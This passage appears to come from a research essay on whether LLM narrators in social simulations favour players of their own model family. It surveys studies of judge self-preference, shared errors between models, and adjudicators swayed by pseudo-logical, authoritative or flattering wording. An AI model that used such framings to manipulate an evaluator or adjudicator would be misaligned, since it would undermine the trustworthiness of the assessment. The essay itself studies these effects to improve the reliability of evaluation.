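Narrators often rule on a single attempt, which is closer to giving a score than to choosing a winner. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that give scores. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, a mix of questions and articles to summarise. The same nine models then scored all 5,364 responses on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators also scored every response, and their average score was the measure of quality.

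The regression describes the score that judge $j$ gives a response:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \sigma_j\,[\text{own response}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's response}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the human score, $\delta_j$ is how lenient the judge is, and $\beta_j$ is how closely it follows the human score. Each bracket equals 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise, so $\sigma_j$ measures self-preference and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ measures the judge family's preference for its relatives. The remaining terms are a constant $\alpha$, an adjustment $\eta_d$ for each of the six qualities, and random error $\varepsilon$.

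The GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families higher than the human scores justified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, overrated both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the researchers note that a self-preference of about 0.02 could matter in a comparison as close as that between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

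The result depends on how well the human scores capture quality. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was low by one common measure, averaging 0.28 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the human scores miss some real quality, it will show up in the regression as favouritism, and strong families will look biased, as Qwen did on the obvious test.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and offer some evidence against it. In one check they replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside each family, and in another they removed the weakest models. GPT and Claude still preferred their relatives in both checks. Missed quality also doesn't easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet would overrate Claude v2, a weaker model.

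The judges in these experiments approved nearly everything. A narrator that lets almost every attempt succeed would also have little room to favour any player, so a preference for players from its own model family would matter most in scenes where success is uncertain.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges could be biased even when scoring against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, if the criteria were subjective. On HealthBench, a test of responses to health questions, Gemma judges tended to overestimate other Gemma models, and the four-billion-parameter Gemma model overestimated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. By analogy, a narrator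 probably has less room for favouritism when ruling on whether Maeve has enough coins than on whether her sales pitch is charming.

### Reading a relative's manner

A judge model can treat models from its own family differently without giving them better scores overall. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit in which a model reads two responses and picks the one that shows more of a given trait, such as politeness or confidence. A later revision tests whether these choices depend on the judge model's family.

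The test covered 40 traits and used responses from ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models to 500 prompts. Two readers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each compared these responses with GPT-4o's. From each reader's comparisons, the toolkit produced a number between −1 and 1 for every model and trait, positive when the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does. The researchers took the difference between the two readers' numbers for each model. GPT models are related to neither reader, so their average difference measures how much the readers disagree in general. The researchers subtracted it from the average differences for Gemini and Claude models, which left the part specific to each family.

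On average, the family preference that remained once quality was held fixed was small. Switching from the Gemini reader to the Claude reader lowered the Gemini models' numbers by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. Individual traits moved much more, but in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. For example, the Gemini reader attributed "makes more confident statements" to Gemini models 0.39 more than the Claude reader did. The largest difference, 0.54, was on "provides conclusions without full reasoning".

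That last trait is a fault, and the Gemini reader found more of it in its own family, so favoritism alone does not explain the differences. Findeis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a reader prefers its own family or the two readers understand a trait differently in a way that happens to match one family's style.

Either cause could matter in a simulation, because narrators describe how characters come across. If one narrator writes that Maeve sounded sure of her price and another writes that she hesitated, Linnea receives a different observation from each and may bargain differently.

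### Shared parts across different developers

Models from different developers can also share a base model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) found signs of family preference among such models. Twelve models that can process both images and text each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

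The researchers arranged the average scores in a grid of judges and caption writers and standardised them twice, first to put all the judges on a common scale and then to do the same for the caption writers. A positive number means a judge scored a writer's captions higher than judges typically did. The numbers are in standard deviations, so they show which judges stand out but not how many points a caption gained.

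Four of the twelve models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo, contain a Qwen language model. When these four scored each other, nine of the twelve results were positive. Only one other possible group of four models had more. Nine is a high count because every model scored its own captions above average, which pushes the typical score from other judges below zero.

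LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the three LLaVA models in the study, favoured its two successors, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. The successors inherited much from it. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connected its image processing to its language model. Koyama and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the preference.

However, they also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers and have no publicly known common base. The developers may have used similar training data, or one model may have been trained on another's output, but their data is not public. A model's name is therefore an imperfect guide to its lineage, and a narrator from another company may still be related to the players' model.

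### A contrary result from story feedback

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small models to give useful feedback on short stories. They used larger models from the same families (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) to judge the feedback and checked those judges for family preference. Awuni and colleagues used the same three models as their larger judges for those families.

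Stahl and colleagues also kept the candidate fixed and compared judges, so their results are fairly comparable with the lifts above. The table shows them in percentage points beside the two runs by Awuni and colleagues.

| Family | Awuni and colleagues, main run | Awuni and colleagues, smaller uncompressed judges | Stahl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | +8.4 | +11.5 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | +3.4 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
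| Qwen 2.5 | +7.6 | +3.7 | −2.8 |

The Qwen judge supported the small model from its own family less than the other two judges did. Stahl and colleagues describe all three effects as minor but give no confidence intervals, so some of the difference from the earlier results may be noise.

Their full grid also shows that a lift can come from low scores by another family's judge. The Gemma judge scored Llama's feedback 5.1 points low, the largest deviation in the grid, while the Llama and Qwen judges scored it 2.6 and 2.4 points high. The Llama judge's apparent preference for its relative therefore comes mostly from the Gemma judge's low score. Awuni and colleagues' estimator has the same weakness, although with four families a single low-scoring judge has less influence on the average.

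The two studies used the same larger judges, so their disagreement probably comes from the texts or the task. For each small model, Stahl and colleagues compared untrained versions with versions they had trained on a reward for feedback that was specific, practical and focused on the story's main problem. They used the same reward for all three families, which may have made the families' writing more alike and less typical of each. Qwen changed the most, and on one collection of stories its score for identifying the main problem rose from 0.336 to 0.973. If judges favour models from their own family because the text is familiar, this training should weaken the preference. That could explain a Qwen lift near zero, but not a negative one.

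Untrained Qwen's feedback ranked around twelfth of the fourteen versions compared, so it lost most of the time regardless of the judge. Few of its comparisons were close enough for a judge's preference for Qwen to change the result.

The task probably matters too. All the candidates wrote bulleted feedback, which leaves less room for a family's usual style than an open-ended request does. The lift Awuni and colleagues measured varied by a factor of two between prompt collections, and for most models, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

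The families also seem to differ in how much their judges prefer relatives. Llama judges showed a weak preference for relatives or none in every study that tested them, while Gemma judges favoured their relatives in all three studies that included them as text-only judges. Developers train their models differently after the base stage, which may affect how strongly a judge responds to its family's style. A result for one family therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

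If familiarity drives family preference, a player's scaffold may weaken that preference, because it pushes the player's writing away from the model's usual style. Stahl and colleagues' training may have weakened it in the same way.

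## Shared beliefs and shared mistakes

A narrator that shares a player's false belief lets the player's unsound plan work, as with the vinegar meant to cure bruises. The shared belief can also be about people. Suppose Maeve organises the porters at Fruitville's market and calls a one-day strike because her model has learned that employers always give in within hours. Real employers often hold out much longer, but if the narrator's model has learned the same thing, the narrator has the employer give in by noon.

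Mistakes like this one concern how people react to threats, how buyers respond to prices, or what institutions will allow. Researchers often run social simulations to learn about these things, so they may mistake a shared false belief for a finding.

Several groups have measured how often two models make the same mistake. They mostly used exam questions, because an answer key makes mistakes easy to count, and none of the models narrated a simulation.

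### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to MMLU questions that two public leaderboards had already collected. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts freely downloadable models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard provided answers from 71 models, including commercial ones, to 14,042 questions with four options.

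Two good models often agree because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On Helm, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

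Two models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because people who write exam questions include wrong options that look plausible. Models may also prefer certain option letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, a preference for certain letters was the largest shared pattern in the errors of 24 models. That pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preferences probably explain little of the agreement across hundreds of models, and plausible wrong options could explain more.

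### Relatives and strong models

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs agree most on wrong answers. The table shows its estimates in percentage points. The last row is the sum of the separate accuracy terms.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for an unrelated pair of average accuracy | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Added if both models have the same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
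| Added if both have the same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models of similar size also agreed more. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer and an architecture raised agreement by about 14 points, more than high accuracy did. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the developer, so two strong models from different companies typically shared more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

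Strong models may share a larger fraction of their mistakes without sharing more mistakes in total, because they make fewer. Some of these shared mistakes may also be correct answers, since accurate models will agree on the right answer even when the answer key is wrong.

Some pairs gave the same wrong answers much more often than the regression would predict. A Llama model that processes images and the related text-only Llama model unsurprisingly gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But for Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%. Both were wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A designer who chose one as narrator and the other as player would have had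 no public reason to suspect that they shared nearly all their mistakes.

Family matters less in some settings. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. With a correlation $r$ between errors, $M$ answers carry as much independent information as

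$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r}$$

answers with unrelated errors. Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones. If narrators and players misjudge quantities such as a fair price for apples in the same way, a narrator on any different model might remove some of the shared error, but most of it would remain.

### Marking with one's own answers

Kim and colleagues also tested a judge that had no way to show a preference. They used one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. A model then gains credit for a wrong answer that matches the judge's, and loses credit for a right answer where the judge was wrong:

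$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Some judges greatly overstated the accuracy of models from their own developer. Style and recognition could not have affected these results, because the judges' answers were fixed in advance.

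For a narrator, $P(\text{both wrong, same answer})$ corresponds to unsound plans that succeed, and $P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$ to sound plans that fail. If Maeve's model is right about something to do with strikes and the narrator's model is wrong about it, her good plan may fail because of the narrator's mistake, which is also why her bad plan succeeded.

A verifier, a model that reads a whole solution and decides whether it is correct, is closer to a narrator than a fixed answer key is. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), 21 models checked their own and one another's solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families.

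In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, every verifier was more likely to approve its own wrong answers than another model's, after adjustment for how lenient the verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. Roytburg and colleagues found instead that most judges treated their own wrong maths answers much like other models' wrong answers, so the effect may depend on the task.

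### Similarity beyond accuracy

The measure Kim and colleagues used counts only the questions that both models get wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that uses all the questions and removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated.

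The researchers first calculate the observed agreement, the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $o$ runs over the options for question $x$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. They then calculate the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

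$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and $n_x$ is the number of options. The similarity score, called CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of one half on questions with ten options, their expected agreement is $0.25 + 0.25/9 \approx 0.28$. An observed agreement of 0.45 then gives a score of about 0.24.

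Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each of 39 models answered them twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers calculated the similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge and also deserve higher marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it stayed statistically significant for all nine judges. In one example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged 71% of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama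 model's. On the multiple-choice version, however, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared knowledge could produce the same pattern without any preference. A judge can easily confirm a correct answer to a question it could have answered itself, and a similar model tends to be right on the same questions. An equally accurate but different model is right more often where the judge is wrong, so the judge scores it lower than it deserves. The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation, and that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

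They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both groups used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued among current frontier models.

### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary writing

A simulation produces ordinary prose, so a measure of similarity that works on prose would be easier to use than exam results. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed one from file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

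$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

where $C$ is the compressed size and $xy$ is one text followed by the other. Two texts may also look alike because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every text, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could not predict.

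They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, and collected 50 responses to each prompt from each model. They then had the same models answer questions from ten tests, including TruthfulQA, which targets common human misconceptions, and measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong options were and subtracted the agreement this would produce. This corrects for the plausible wrong options that affect Kim and colleagues' figures.

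Models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer mistakes. After the researchers controlled for the models' ability and how similar their texts were in meaning, the rank correlation between compression distance and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but its confidence interval excluded zero on only four. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Similarity of meaning helped predict shared mistakes only when the researchers also accounted for compression distance.

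The link accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. It also depends on the shuffling correction, since without it, greater distance went with slightly more shared mistakes. The result still suggests that text unrelated to the mistakes can show some of the blind spots two models have in common. Tieman and Markou tested models without memory or tools, and say that an agent's scaffold might strengthen or weaken the differences.

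### When the narrator makes the mistake first

The narrator can also introduce a false belief. When it writes that Linnea's apple is brown inside, Linnea should believe it, because writing it makes it true in Fruitville. But the narrator may also write that buyers always choose the cheapest fruit. If Linnea accepts this and uses it in later plans, her behaviour becomes a worse guide to how people act.

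*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied which false statements a model accepts. In the main experiment, nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families solved arithmetic problems. The researchers sampled 48 unaided answers to each problem from each model and found the model's most common wrong answer. They then gave the model the problem again with a message proposing either that answer or a wrong answer the model had not given. The two wrong answers were about equally far from the correct answer, and either both or neither had the right last digit.

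All nine models accepted their own usual wrong answers more often than other wrong answers. The gap was largest in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, which accepted its usual wrong answer 65.4% of the time and other wrong answers 6.4% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their usual wrong answers 99% of the time and other wrong answers 63% to 66% of the time. The gap was smallest, at about 6 percentage points, in a small Qwen model that accepted almost everything.

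Kawada and Kellis describe the process with an equation. Let $q(v)$ be the probability a model gives to a false answer $v$ before it sees the message, and $q(y)$ the probability it gives to the true answer $y$. After the message, the probabilities become $p(v)$ and $p(y)$, and

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the push that the message gives the false answer and $w$ is the weight the model gives to its earlier leaning. A reasoner that updated by the rules of probability would have a $w$ of 1. In the arithmetic experiments it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their own views, but their leanings still mattered. Suppose a player's model finds one false claim 100 times as probable as another and the narrator states both equally firmly. With a $w$ of 0.4, the odds of the more probable claim end up $100^{0.4}$, or about 6.3, times as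 high.

A model's most common wrong answer is also the one another copy of the model is most likely to give. A narrator that runs on the same model as the player should therefore tend to make the false statements the player accepts most easily. This is an inference, because Kawada and Kellis wrote the messages themselves.

In all nine models, the message "I believe the answer is" was also less persuasive than a report of what a calculator had shown. Narrators usually state events without hedging, which is closer to the calculator report.

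The models often adopted mistakes they could recognize. In logic puzzles, eleven of twelve models correctly rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions when researchers asked them to check each one. But when the researchers presented the same solutions as suggested answers, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of those they had rejected. A player might therefore act on a narrator's claim even if it would judge that claim false when asked to check it.

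### A worked example

In a hypothetical simulation, one plan in five rests on a false premise. A same-family narrator shares the player's mistake 60% of the time, a cross-family narrator shares it 35% of the time, and either narrator blocks the plan whenever it does not share the mistake. Unsound plans then succeed in $0.20 \times 0.60 = 12\%$ of turns with the same-family narrator and $0.20 \times 0.35 = 7\%$ with the cross-family one. Over 100 turns, five more false premises become true in the simulation with the same-family narrator.

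Kim and colleagues' data provide a rough check on these invented rates. Their 60% for Helm is not the right number to compare, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and a narrator may know better than the player. What matters is how often the narrator makes the same mistake given that the player is wrong. Let $b$ be the rate of agreement when both models are wrong and $s$ the rate when at least one is wrong. If the two models are equally accurate,

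$$P(\text{narrator makes the same mistake} \mid \text{player is wrong}) = \frac{2}{1/b + 1/s}$$

This follows because the share of questions that at least one model gets wrong and the share that both get wrong add up to twice each model's error rate. The table shows the formula's results for the regression estimates at average model accuracy, still assuming that one plan in five is unsound.

| Narrator and player | Narrator shares the mistake | Turns in which an unsound plan succeeds |
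|---|---|---|
| Example, same family | 60% | 12% |
| Example, different families | 35% | 7% |
| Hugging Face, same developer and architecture | 46% | 9.1% |
| Hugging Face, unrelated | 30% | 6.0% |
| Helm, same developer | 37% | 7.5% |
| Helm, different developers | 34% | 6.9% |

The 35% figure for a narrator from a different model family is about right for these data, but 60% is high for a typical related narrator. The 60% figure may be more accurate when the narrator and the player run on exactly the same model. The measured difference between related and unrelated narrators is about three turns in 100 on Hugging Face and less than one on Helm.

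The example also assumes that a narrator blocks every plan based on a false premise it does not share. Kawada and Kellis' puzzle results suggest that a model may go along with a proposal that it would reject if asked to check it. If the narrator lets half of these plans through, unsound plans succeed in 16% of turns with the same-family narrator and 13.5% with the cross-family one. Leniency would then cause more false successes than shared lineage does.

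### Outcomes without an answer key

Nearly all these measurements depend on questions with known answers, and social outcomes often have none. For example, nobody can look up whether the porters of Fruitville would have won their strike. A researcher can show that two models share a belief about strikes, but needs evidence about real strikes to call that belief a mistake. Even that evidence may not settle the question, because some one-day strikes succeed.

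Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closer to this situation. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer added only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The researchers note that such ratings are subjective. The human ratings also raise the correlation, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every model appears to rate it too high.

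Forecasts of real events can eventually be checked. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of this is due to luck, since two perfect forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would have the same error whether or not it happened. But luck affects human forecasters too, and the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them. Models from the three companies therefore seem to share many expectations about how events will turn out, and those expectations might affect the rulings of a narrator from any of the three.

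## How a biased ruling becomes a different outcome

A narrator's ruling becomes part of the simulated world, whereas a judge's verdict leaves the finished texts unchanged. Once the narrator has written that the bruise on Linnea's apple is shallow, Linnea is bargaining over a good apple, and Maeve has to respond to that fact. Over a whole simulation, a small preference in the rulings may lead to a different ending, or later events may cancel its effect.

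### What a narrator does that a judge does not

Narrators decide more than whether an attempt succeeds. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) describes a Concordia simulation with an added component that determines whether an action affects other agents, and how. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn-based mode in which the narrator may also choose the order of play. A narrator could therefore help Maeve without ruling on her sales pitch, for example by letting her speak before Linnea.

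Designers can also take decisions away from the narrator. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated game master for a simplified version of Dungeons and Dragons. One model decides whether each action is allowed, another describes what happens, and in battles a twenty-sided die determines the result. Family preference cannot affect the die roll, but it can affect which actions are allowed and how they are described.

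The table lists differences between judging and narrating that could change the size of a family preference. The right-hand column is inferred from the results on judges, not measured.

| What differs when a model narrates | Likely effect on family preference |
|---|---|
| Later turns build on each ruling | Stronger, because an early advantage can carry forward |
| Most outcomes have no answer key | Stronger, because judges showed less bias on criteria that were easy to verify |
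| The narrator may decide who is affected and who acts next | Stronger, because there are more decisions to influence |
| An intention is often a single sentence | Weaker, because a short text carries few signs of the model that wrote it |
| Often only one player acts | Weaker, because the narrator has no rival text to prefer it to |
| Code or dice settle part of the outcome | Weaker, because neither depends on who wrote the text |
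| Players store the narrator's sentences in memory | Unclear, because all players may begin to write more like the narrator, which would narrow the gap between families |

A ruling also matters only if the story responds to it. Six of the nine experienced players who tried Berlaimont and colleagues' system answered "no" or "rather no" when asked whether their choices had an impact. The researchers attributed this partly to a conflict between keeping the plot coherent and adapting it to the players. If a narrator returns to its planned story whatever the players do, a biased ruling changes little, but researchers would also learn little about the players from such a simulation.

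### Wording can change a ruling

Family preference can affect a simulation only if rulings depend on how a player words an attempt as well as on what the player attempts. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether wording affects rulings. In Call of Cthulhu, a tabletop role-playing game, risky actions require a dice roll and routine actions simply succeed. The models' only task was to read a description of the scene and a player's statement and decide whether the player had to roll.

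The researchers treated each statement as an intention combined with a rhetorical style, $S = I \oplus R$. They kept the intention and the facts of the scene fixed and varied the style. In one scene, a player wants to leap from a rain-slicked tile roof to a balcony across a wide gap. The table shows how the four versions of the statement differ and how often the 22 models ruled wrongly in each style.

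| Style | What the player says about the jump | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The player will take a running start and try to jump. | 3.6% |
| Omission | The player successfully leaps across. | 6.8% |
| Authority | The player is an imperial scout, used to rooftop chases. | 9.6% |
| Pseudo-logic | The rain on the tiles creates friction that will carry the player further. | 17.1% |

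Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each wrote 1,792 samples covering 16 skills in four settings, from 1920s cities to ancient China. The action was risky in 1,536 of each model's samples and routine in the other 256. Experienced players and game masters reviewed all the samples and corrected some. The 22 models that ruled on the full set of 5,376 came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and the newest dated from June 2026.

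Nearly all the mistakes were lenient. On average, the models let 9.3% of risky actions succeed without a roll, but required a roll for only 0.08% of routine ones. The models' failure rates in the table include routine actions, which made up one sample in seven and almost never led to a mistake. For risky actions alone, the rates are slightly higher, at about 4% for neutral statements and 20% for pseudo-logic. If a roll would have succeeded half the time, adding a bad argument to the same plan raises its chance of success by about eight percentage points.

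Models differed greatly in how easily a bad argument swayed them. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 8.3% on neutral statements to 43.1% on pseudo-logic, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones in the same family. Neither of the two models built for extended reasoning did better than comparable models, but two are too few to be sure.

Berlaimont and colleagues found similar differences in a smaller test of the model that approves actions in their game. They tried eleven kinds of persuasion, including begging, flattery and false claims about the rules, with ten prompts for each kind and twenty runs of each prompt. Most attempts failed, but persuasion worked much more often on Llama 3.3 than on Gemma 2.

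These results matter for players that run on language models because such players often give reasons for their actions. A scaffold that requires a plan before an action tends to produce statements containing "because". Maeve's claim that vinegar removes bruises is a pseudo-logical statement of this kind, and a narrator might accept it without sharing the belief.

### The family test within the Call of Cthulhu study

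Chen, Shen and colleagues also checked whether models were more lenient towards statements written by models from their own family. The raw failure rates can't be used to test this, because they varied too much with which of the three models wrote the samples. The average failure rate was 17.0% for samples written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and only 2.1% for those written by GPT-5.4. The raw rates therefore make GPT models seem to resist their own family's statements and Gemini models seem to fall for theirs.

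The researchers then calculated an expected failure rate from the strength of each writer's samples and the general robustness of each model family. They divided the actual rate by the expected one, so a ratio above 1 would mean that models were more lenient than expected towards samples from their own family. The ratio was 1.11 for GPT (3.5% actual, about 3.2% expected), 1.11 for Gemini (14.9% actual, about 13.4% expected) and 0.88 for Claude, whose models were stricter than expected. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic family effect.

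This test is closer to narration than the experiments on judges are, and it is evidence against a large family preference when the rules are clear and the action is physical. It is weaker evidence about social scenes, such as the haggling and persuasion that make up much of what happens in Fruitville. The test left out skills such as persuasion and intimidation because human game masters rule on them so differently, and judges have shown more bias where criteria are subjective.

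The difference between the writers also suggests a problem unrelated to shared lineage. A player running on Gemini 3.5 Flash might get past any narrator more often than one running on GPT-5.4 because of how it phrases its attempts. Some of the gap comes from the scenes, which each writer also made up. Even neutral statements wrongly passed 6.7% of the time in Gemini's scenes, compared with 0.3% in GPT's. The rest of the gap would remain with a different narrator.

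### From five points to a different result

Awuni and colleagues measured lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points, which suggest that a judge would raise a related model's chance of winning an even contest from 0.50 to about 0.55. Suppose a narrator gives a related player the same advantage in every ruling.

Maeve's strike might depend on four rulings in a row. The porters must come to the meeting, the guard must look away, the gate must stay shut and the replacement workers must turn back. If each has an even chance, the whole plan succeeds with probability

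$$0.50^4 = 6.3\%, \qquad \text{or with the tilt} \qquad 0.55^4 = 9.2\%.$$

The plan succeeds almost 50% more often, although the difference is only 2.9 percentage points. As a plan gets longer, the ratio between the two probabilities grows, but the gap in points shrinks after the second step because long plans rarely succeed either way. Researchers who study rare events, such as successful revolutions, will notice the ratio, while those who study common events will notice the gap.

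In other scenes, two players compete over a series of rulings and whoever wins more of them comes out ahead. With nine contested rulings and a probability $p$ of winning each, the chance of winning at least five is

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

The favored side's chance of winning is 50% when $p$ is 0.50 and about 62% when $p$ is 0.55. With the same 0.55 tilt, it rises to about 69% with 25 contested rulings and about 84% with 99, because the outcome depends less on luck as the number of rulings grows.

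When a narrator lets most attempts succeed, favouring a player changes the chance of success on any single ruling by less, but it can still considerably affect a plan with several steps. Raising the probability of success from 0.50 to 0.55 multiplies the odds by 11/9. The table shows the effect of the same change in odds on attempts that are more likely to succeed.

| Chance of success per ruling | With the tilt | Four successes in a row | With the tilt |
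|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| 75% | 78.6% | 31.6% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 65.6% | 70.6% |

When nine attempts in ten succeed anyway, the tilt adds less than two points to each ruling, but five points to the four-step plan.

### When rulings depend on each other

All these figures assume that the result of one ruling does not change the chances in the next, and that the tilt is the same every time. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in a simulation, and the departures do not all shift the figures in the same direction.

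A narrator that keeps its story consistent will repeat itself. Once it has described the guard as lazy, he will probably stay lazy. If the first ruling settled all the others, nine contested rulings would amount to one, and the related player would win 55% of the time instead of 62%. If the correlation between the nine rulings were 0.25, they would carry about as much independent information as three, and the figure would be roughly 57%.

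One success can also make the next more likely. Porters who see a crowd at the meeting, for example, are more willing to hold the gate. Suppose each success raises the chance of every later step by five points. The four-step plan then succeeds in $0.50 \times 0.55 \times 0.60 \times 0.65 = 10.7\%$ of runs without the tilt and $0.55 \times 0.60 \times 0.65 \times 0.70 = 15.0\%$ with it. The tilt now adds 4.3 points, compared with 2.9 when success doesn't affect later steps.

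If Linnea keeps losing, she may change her tactics or find an ally, which would reduce the effect of the narrator's bias. A narrator prompted to tell an exciting story may also reduce it by giving the weaker side a lucky break. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe storytelling setups like this, in which a satisfying story takes priority over consistent procedure.

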